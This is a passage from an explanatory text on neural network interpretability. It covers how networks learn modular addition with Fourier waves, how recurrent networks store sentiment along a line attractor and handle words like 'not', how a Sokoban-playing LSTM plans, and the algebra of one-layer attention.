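The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the rest. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

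### Waves that look like noise

Suppose a unit in a smaller network, with $p = 7$, gives each number $n$ the weight $\cos(2\pi\cdot 3n/7)$. This wave goes round three times as $n$ runs through the seven numbers. From 0 to 6, the weights are

$$1,\; -0.90,\; 0.62,\; -0.22,\; -0.22,\; 0.62,\; -0.90.$$

They jump up and down with no obvious pattern. In the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, the same weights are

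$$1,\; 0.62,\; -0.22,\; -0.90,\; -0.90,\; -0.22,\; 0.62,$$

which is one smooth wave. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reorder the inputs of each unit in this way. For a wave of frequency $k$, they count in steps of $d$, where $kd = 1$ modulo $p$. Here $d = 5$, because 3 × 5 = 15 = 1.

Reordering works for one wave at a time, but a coordinate of an embedding can be a mixture of several. The discrete Fourier transform separates them. If $p$ is odd, any list of $p$ numbers $x_n$ can be written as

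$$x_n = c + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\Big(u_k\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{p} + v_k\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{p}\Big).$$

This is a change of basis that describes the list by the waves it contains instead of by its value at each number. Nanda and colleagues applied it to each of the 128 coordinates and measured the overall size of each wave across them. Rotating the embedding space would not change these sizes, so it doesn't matter that the individual coordinates have no meaning.

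Any list can be written this way, but only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, whereas random weights would have spread over all 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place the numbers on a circle, with $n$ at the point $(\cos wn, \sin wn)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding therefore contains several circles, one for each frequency, each with the numbers in a different order.

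### Adding 3 and 5 on a circle

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The embedding supplies four values:

$$\cos 3w = -0.90,\quad \sin 3w = 0.43,\quad \cos 5w = -0.22,\quad \sin 5w = -0.97.$$

The angle-addition formulas combine them:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62,$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb = -0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78.$$

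The number 1 is at the point (0.62, 0.78). The remainder needs no separate calculation, because eight steps around a circle of seven evenly spaced points end at the same place as one step.

To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. It then adds the scores from its different frequencies:

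| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its lead over the next-best answer is only 0.38. With 113 numbers the lead can be much smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies brings its total to about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

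The input weights do only the first of these steps, looking up a cosine and a sine for $a$ and $b$ separately. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention step (which moves information between positions) and the perceptron after it compute the products. The weights from the perceptron to the outputs, which contain $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$, then calculate the scores.

### Testing the account

The researchers checked this by replacing or removing parts of the computation. They measured the loss, the error that training reduces, on pairs that were not in the training data. Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

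| Change | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 perceptron units with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of perceptron activity for the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, each used a different set of three or four frequencies, and removing that set raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

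All these changes are to the perceptron or the output, so they test the embedding only indirectly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, changed the embedding in networks with $p = 59$. They kept only its six largest principal components, which formed three circles. An ordinary transformer still got every answer right. A version whose attention gave both numbers a fixed, equal weight scored 91.4% with all three circles and 32.8% with a single circle.

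At the start of training, the embedding is unreadable even in the right basis. In Nanda's network, the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, mainly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes into training. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of this task, the output weights usually form a visible pattern before the embedding settles.

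### Perceptrons on the same task

A network doesn't need attention or a learned embedding to find these waves. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a perceptron with one hidden layer and two one-hot vectors as input, and gave a formula for weights that solve the task. A unit with frequency $k$ gives the first number the weight $\cos(wa + \varphi)$ and the second $\cos(wb + \psi)$, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are phases. The unit then squares the sum. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the two angles,

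$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B).$$

Only the last term depends on $a + b$ alone. Gromov isolates it by giving the unit's output weights the phase $\varphi + \psi$. The useful terms of different units then reinforce each other, while the unwanted ones have random phases and largely cancel if there are enough units. Trained networks come close to this solution, with output phases clustered around $\varphi + \psi$. The same weights work with ReLUs, but reaching full accuracy takes more units.

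He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same pattern in a network with 512 ReLU units and $p = 23$. Their network uses the same weights for both numbers, so $\varphi = \psi$ and the output phase should be $2\varphi$, as they observed. Each unit's input weights followed a single cosine almost perfectly, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. The researchers also explain how a unit ends up with its frequency. Its random starting weights contain several frequencies, and the one that starts out strong and with well-matched input and output phases grows fastest.

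This explanation has limits. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with only one unit need not settle on one frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks whose input weights look less like cosines than like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. In the paper's hand-built networks, square waves gave the best accuracy with ReLUs, and cosines gave the best accuracy with squaring activations.

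McCracken and colleagues found that perceptrons with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use about $p/2$ frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, but the researchers don't know why.

### One algorithm or several?

Zhong and colleagues call the method in the worked example the Clock. They argue that networks with weak attention use another method, the Pizza, because such networks have no easy way to multiply cosines. The Pizza starts from the same circles but averages the two embedding vectors. For 3 and 5, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which points at 206 degrees, or four steps. Doubling the angle gives eight steps, which is the position of 1. ReLUs can approximate the doubling, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ and an absolute value takes only two ReLUs.

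The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to the centre. Its score for an answer is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c),$$

so its confidence depends on the difference between the numbers, whereas the Clock's doesn't. In the network with fixed attention, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock's. As Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention in other networks, their measurements shifted fairly sharply from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern.

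Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They examined the weighted sums, before the ReLU, of all the perceptron units with the same frequency, for every pair of numbers. A Clock should produce a circle, since only $a + b$ matters, and a Pizza should produce a filled disc. But a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published produced a disc, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Only perceptrons with separate weights for the two numbers produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), which becomes the disc when projected onto two dimensions.

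This is strong evidence against a pure Clock at that stage of the network. It doesn't show that the networks are the same throughout, because Zhong and colleagues measured differences in their final outputs. It also conflicts less than it may seem with the finding that units compute products of cosines, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' outputs, and a ReLU applied to a sum of two cosines can produce such products.

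McCracken and colleagues propose a more general description that covers both methods. The Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, as 91 can into 7 and 13, but each frequency can still narrow down the candidates. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 to 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 to 1, 3 and 6, so only 1 gets a positive score from all three.

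This broad description explains little about how any one network does the arithmetic, but it predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The researchers found this growth in transformers and perceptrons.

It is also uncertain how common the circles are. Zhong and colleagues tested for circles in the embeddings of transformers they had trained to perfect accuracy. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. But the test is strict because it requires the four largest principal components to be nearly pure waves. An embedding with two equally strong circles could fail if its components mix them.

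### Knowing which basis to try

Nanda got the first clue from the network's activations. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, explains that most of them, including the attention patterns, rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed, which made waves a natural way to describe them.

The task itself also points to waves. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ leaves the answer unchanged, so what matters is how the weights behave when the numbers shift around the circle. A shift turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency:

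$$\cos w(n+1) = \cos w\,\cos wn - \sin w\,\sin wn.$$

Each frequency can therefore be treated separately. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this also holds during training. The data statistics that drive the main weight updates are themselves shifts, so the frequencies develop almost independently.

Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used the wrong transform. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 (3⁴) by 5 (3⁵), one can add the exponents to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ = 6 is the correct product. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the embedding has only a few frequencies.

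Analyzing networks that learn other operations takes different mathematical tools, and even the right tools may not settle which algorithm a network uses. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the ordinary Fourier transform is specific to modular addition, and studies networks that learn other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. It concludes that these networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others later examined networks trained in the same way and found a different method, based on sorting the reorderings into groups.

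## Recurrent networks that read reviews word by word

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, its state, which it updates after each item. If $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word and $x_t$ stands for the current word, then

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The function $F$ has the same weights at every step. At the end of a restaurant review, a linear readout turns the last state into a score, which is above zero if the network classifies the review as positive. Recurrent networks were the standard tool for text until transformers replaced them.

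A recurrent network's input weights apply directly to words, so one can rank the vocabulary by them, as in any first layer. But a word's effect also depends on the network's state when it reads the word. For example, "bad" has the same input weights on its own as in "not bad", but "bad" should lower a review's score and "not bad" should raise it a little.

### The gates of an LSTM

The best-known recurrent design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It keeps two lists of numbers, a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, and updates them as follows:

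$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_{cx}x_t + W_{ch}h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t\circ c_{t-1} + i_t\circ\tilde c_t\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
h_t &= o_t\circ\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

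- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old memory remains.
- The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is the new content.
- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state, which goes to the readout and to the gates at the next word.

Each of the four has its own weights for the current word and for the previous hidden state. A word can therefore add content, erase old content, or keep its own content from being added.

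### How one word changes the memory

To find the effect of a small change in $x_t$ on the memory cell, we can differentiate the equation for $c_t$. The old memory $c_{t-1}$ and the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ do not depend on the current word, so only $f_t$, $i_t$ and $\tilde c_t$ vary. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, and that of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$. The product rule gives three terms:

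$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} =
\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1}\circ f_t\circ(1-f_t)\big)W_{fx}}_{\text{through the forget gate}}
+ \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde c_t\circ i_t\circ(1-i_t)\big)W_{ix}}_{\text{through the input gate}}
+ \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(i_t\circ(1-\tilde c_t^{\,2})\big)W_{cx}}_{\text{through the candidate}}$$

This matrix is the input Jacobian of the memory cell. The three weight matrices are fixed after training, but the factors in front of them depend on the state. For example, if a forget gate is very close to 0 or 1, $f(1-f)$ is almost zero, and a small change in the input has hardly any effect through that gate.

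In this example, a memory cell has a single entry, and a word has weights of −2 to the forget gate, 1 to the input gate and 1 to the candidate. The forget gate is at 0.9 before the word's contribution. The table shows the word's effect in three states.

| State | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Jacobian | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory ($c_{t-1}=0$, $i=0.5$, $\tilde c=0$) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
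| Full memory ($c_{t-1}=4$, $i=0.5$, $\tilde c=0$) | −0.72 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −0.85 |
| Input gate nearly closed ($c_{t-1}=0$, $i=0.1$, $\tilde c=0.8$) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The same word raises an empty memory and lowers a full one, because in the full memory it erases more than it adds. The last column gives the change when the word is input at full strength. This change differs from the Jacobian, most of all for the full memory, because the Jacobian is exact only for very small changes and a whole word is a large change.

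### A line that stores the sentiment

An LSTM has hundreds of such entries, and plots of them over the course of a review look like noise. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues instead studied the state as a whole. They trained four kinds of network to tell positive reviews from negative ones: an LSTM, two simpler gated designs (the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, and the update gate network) and a recurrent network without gates. The three datasets were Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank).

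In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions within the space spanned by these components, while neutral words barely moved it.

The researchers then looked for fixed points, states that stay the same when the input is zero. They took states from real reviews, adjusted each one to minimise the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, 0)$, and kept those for which this distance fell below a very small threshold. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. The points lay along a slightly curved line whose direction matched the readout weights, so the position on the line was in effect the current sentiment score.

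Such a line is called a line attractor. If something pushes the state off the line, the state soon returns to it, but a shift along the line persists. Seung used the same idea in 1996 to explain how the brain keeps the eyes still.

To measure how long a push lasts, the researchers approximated the network near each fixed point $h^*$ by a linear system:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\text{rec}}(h_{t-1}-h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}x_t.$$

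$J^{\text{inp}}$ is the input Jacobian of the whole state, and $J^{\text{rec}}$ describes how the new state depends on the old one. In this approximation, what remains of a word $x$ after $k$ more steps is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}}x\big).$$

Each term is a mode of the system. The eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ is the factor by which the mode shrinks at each step, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the mode's direction in the state, and the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of an input goes into the mode. The time constant $\tau_a = |1/\ln|\lambda_a||$ is the number of tokens after which 37% of the mode is left.

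The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over the length of an average Yelp review, around 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its size and the next two keep about 17%. The slowest mode therefore carries most of the information that lasts from the beginning of a review to its end.

### The part of a word that the network retains

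Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the number $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}}x$ the "input projection", where $\ell_1$ belongs to the slowest mode. It measures how much of a word's effect the network retains, which can be very different from the word's immediate effect. (More generally, "input projection" means multiplying the input by a network's first weights.)

Suppose the state has two coordinates, the first of which is the position on the line, and

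$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The slowest mode has $\lambda_1 = 1$, $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\ell_1 = (1, 1)$. A word that pushes the state by (0, 1) does not at first move it along the line. The push then becomes (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and eventually (1, 0), which is entirely along the line. The word's input projection is 0 + 1 = 1. A word that pushes by (1, −1) moves the state along the line at once, but the push shrinks to (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), and vanishes, and its input projection is 1 − 1 = 0.

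In the trained networks, positive and negative words had input projections of opposite sign, and neutral words had projections close to zero, at fixed points all along the line. The researchers had sorted the words by their weights in a separate word-count classifier, which gives each word one weight and adds up the weights. What the network retains of a word therefore agrees with the word's weight in that classifier, at least for the 100 clearly positive, 100 clearly negative and 100 neutral words tested.

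They concluded that these networks mostly count positive and negative words. The accuracies support this:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the word count beat all four networks. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where it was about two points. The line appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

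The line seems to come from the task more than from recurrent networks in general. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, used the same method on networks that sort spoken commands into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. In each network they found three to five stable fixed points and 4 to 16 saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. The final states still formed seven clusters, one for each type of command. With fewer stable points than clusters, the network cannot store each answer at its own stable point. Separate stable points may be unnecessary here because commands are short and the network gives its answer right after the last word.

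### What the linear approximation leaves out

The linear system's prediction of the LSTM's next state was off by about 10% of the size of the whole state, which can be large compared with the change that one word makes. These errors add up over a review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linear version is less accurate because it approximates this particular network, not because the task needs complicated computation.

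The approximation also can't represent context. It adds up the effects of the words separately, so the effect of "not bad" is the effect of "not" plus the effect of "bad". In the real network, the input Jacobian depends on the state, as in the example with the full and empty memories, so "not" can change the effect of "bad" by changing the state first. The linear system misses this interaction because it uses the Jacobian at a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that such phrases accounted for the missing two points on Yelp.

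### "Not" and "extremely"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo confirmed in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) that word order matters. When they shuffled the words in each Yelp review, a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to roughly that of a model that only counts words.

They first studied the effect in an artificial language where words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. In a network trained on this language, ordinary words moved the state along the line, but the two modifiers pushed it off the line, into regions where the input Jacobian was different. The push lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", matching the rules of the language.

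Real reviews come without a list of modifiers, so the researchers searched for them among the 10,000 most common words. For each word, they started from a state $h^*$ on the line, fed in the word to get a new state $h^{\text{mod}}$, and computed

$$\Delta J = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*).$$

They treated a word as a modifier if $\Delta J$ was large, as measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This picked out "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "worst" and "poisoning". It also picked out "zero" and "five", which makes sense because reviews mention "zero stars" or "five stars".

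If $w$ is the list of readout weights, $w^\top\Delta J\,x$ measures how much the modifier changes the effect of the next word $x$ on the score. After "the", this quantity was close to zero for every word tested. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", the changes had the opposite signs.

The states that followed the modifiers lay almost in a plane, with two directions accounting for 96.2% of their variance. States after words like "not" were in one part of the plane, and states after words like "extremely" were in another. The effect faded as the state returned to the line, with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. At those rates, 21% and 39% of the effect would be left after four tokens.

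Removing these directions from the state after every word lowered the GRU's accuracy by about as much as shuffling the reviews. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The network therefore depends on this small part of its state for context, which the geometry alone would not have shown.

The network also uses the same directions at the start of a review. Its learned initial state lies off the line and amplifies the first words much as "extremely" would. Without this amplification, the network misclassified 68 more test reviews, or 0.17%.

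An LSTM trained on the same reviews gave very similar results, and its equations show how the state can have this effect. The word's weights to the two gates and the candidate stay the same, but the state changes how much each set counts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted a formula of the same general form to the GRU:

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(m_p\cdot(h-h^*)\big)A_p.$$

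The matrices $A_p$ are fixed, and the state only determines how strongly each one applies. One matrix captured 83% of the variation in the Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%.

The plain network barely distinguished "not awesome" from "awesome". Its units compute $h = \tanh(W_x x + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$, so the effect of an input on a unit is the input's weight times $1-h^2$. Because $1-h^2$ is never negative, the state can weaken a word's effect on a unit but cannot reverse it. Several units together could still reverse a word's effect on the score, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that plain networks fail because they are hard to train, not because they lack the capacity.

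**Extending the word count.** If this account is right, adding modifiers to a word count should recover most of what the network gains from context. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave every word its usual weight plus extra weights that apply only after a modifier and fade exponentially with distance from it. Suppose "good" has a weight of 1 and an extra weight of −2 after "not", which fades with a time constant of four words. Then "good" contributes $1 - 2e^{-1/4} = -0.56$ directly after "not" and $1 - 2e^{-2} = 0.73$ eight words after it.

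| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With extra weights after modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With extra weights for the start and end of the review too | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the fullest version recovered 2.06 of the 2.27 points between the word-count model and the best network, or just over 90%. On IMDB, it beat the GRU but recovered only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage over the word-count model. The extended models were trained from scratch, so their accuracy shows that the mechanism is enough for most of the task. The evidence that the GRU uses this mechanism comes from removing the directions.

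### Saturated gates

The work on sentiment treats the state as a whole and gives little information about individual gates. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, had examined the gates of networks trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. They counted a gate as left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and measured how often each gate was left-saturated and how often it was right-saturated.

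Some forget gates were almost always close to 1, so their cells kept adding up information over long stretches. Other cells had a recognisable function. One was high at the start of each line and decayed with every character. Another stayed active inside quotation marks, even for a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had only passed errors back over 100 characters.

Many gates in the second and third layers were nearly binary, while those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues found this pattern in all their models and wrote that they struggled to explain it. Judging by its gates, the first layer of a three-layer GRU seemed to make little use of its previous state and mainly process the current character.

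A two-layer LSTM that classifies radio signals had a similar division between its layers. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) reports no right-saturated forget gates in the first layer and much longer memory in the second. In these networks, the early layer seems to describe the recent input, and later layers seem to keep track of it over time.

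Saturation is a coarse measure, though. A forget gate fixed at 0.9 halves the cell's memory in about seven steps, while one fixed at 0.999 takes almost 700, yet both meet the threshold. The statistics also don't show which inputs open or close a gate. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) applied the same measure to a small GRU and warns that such results are not easy to interpret.

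### The memory as a weighted sum

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested which parts of the LSTM matter by removing them. Substituting the equation for $c_t$ into itself repeatedly gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j}\Big(i_j\circ f_{j+1}\circ f_{j+2}\circ\cdots\circ f_t\Big)\circ\tilde c_j.$$

The memory is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far. If a word enters with an input gate of 0.8 and the next two forget gates are 0.9 and 0.5, its weight is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. (A transformer's attention also forms weighted sums over words, but it computes the weights differently.)

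Each candidate normally depends on both the previous hidden state and the current word. Levy and colleagues replaced the candidate with $W_{cx}x_j$, which depends only on the current word, and retrained the network. In another version, they also removed the hidden state from the gates.

| Network | Language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | Translation (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
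| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 38.19 |
| Candidate from the current word only | 80.5 | 37.84 |
| Candidate and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 26.52 |

Removing the gates hurt performance badly, while making the candidate independent of context hardly hurt it at all. This makes input weights easier to interpret, because in the simplified network each word has a fixed content that one can look up, and context only changes how much that content counts. But the simplified networks were trained separately, so the result doesn't show that a full LSTM works this way. A full LSTM might use the previous hidden state in its candidates.

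Many newer recurrent layers resemble the version whose gates depend only on the current input. *M²RNN* (2026) uses a forget gate of this kind and notes that Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, two designs found in current language models, have similar ones. In the Qwen3.5 language models, three out of four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, give the forget gate of one of their heads as

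$$\alpha_t = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\mathrm{softplus}(a_t + b)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are fixed after training, $a_t$ is a linear function of the layer's current input, and softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU. In the first block, that input comes from the token's own embedding, so one could list a rate of forgetting for every token in the vocabulary.

Mia and Amini doubled $\lambda$ in every recurrent layer, which squares each gate's value if its input stays the same. A constant gate of 0.99 becomes 0.98, so a memory halves in 34 tokens instead of 69. On a set of mathematics problems, this made the models' written reasoning 12.2% to 22.6% shorter, with no detected loss of accuracy, while slower forgetting made the reasoning longer. The gates clearly affect behaviour, but the edit changed all the recurrent layers at once, so it doesn't show what the early ones contribute. In Mamba,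 the early gates may do less than the later ones. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that on repeating sequences, the early gates followed the rhythm of the input but changed little in size, and that gate values grew with depth.

### From a Sokoban board to a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each and runs through all of them three times before every move. The layers are convolutional, so each square of the board has its own memory and gates.

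The board reaches the gates through two convolutions with no nonlinearity between them, so the researchers could multiply the weights along this path into a single 9-by-9 template from the board's colours to each gate. The result is exact except at the edges of the board. These templates show positions relative to a square, whereas the weight maps of the game-playing perceptrons show fixed places on the board.

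Of the 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves. If a channel for "right" is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square (or, in some channels, to move the player right). The input templates start the plan by activating a few squares near the boxes, the player and the targets. The recurrent weights then extend it one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

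If a box has to travel five squares to the right, the plan might start with the "right" channel active at the box's square and at the square before the target. The plan then extends inward by one square from each end, leaving a gap of one square, which the next extension fills. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

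To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels but 53.2% for the player's channels, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had the same kinds of channels and connections.

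The gates play a different role here than in the language tasks of Levy and colleagues. Replacing the forget gates with their average values lowered the share of levels solved by only 2.66%, while replacing the memory carried over from the previous move with its average lowered it by 21.28%. Replacing the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore carries its plan from one move to the next mainly through the hidden state.

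Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no reason they could identify.

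## Transformers with a single layer of attention

A recurrent network can use only what its state retains of earlier words. A transformer keeps a separate vector, called the residual stream, for every token, and its attention heads copy information directly from earlier positions to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small transformers that have attention layers but no perceptrons. If such a model has a single layer, one can rewrite all its weights as tables with an entry for each pair of tokens.

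### The attention equations

Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_i = W_K x_i,\qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}.$$

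The sum stops at $i$ because the model has to predict the next token without seeing it. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream:

$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j.$$

Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. Most of the models Elhage and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, with 64 numbers in each query, key and value, and 768 in the residual stream.

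### Two tables for each head

In the first layer, $x_i = W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector of the token and $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. (This leaves aside the token's position and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step.) The score becomes

$$q_i\cdot k_j = t_i^\top\big(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\big)\,t_j.$$

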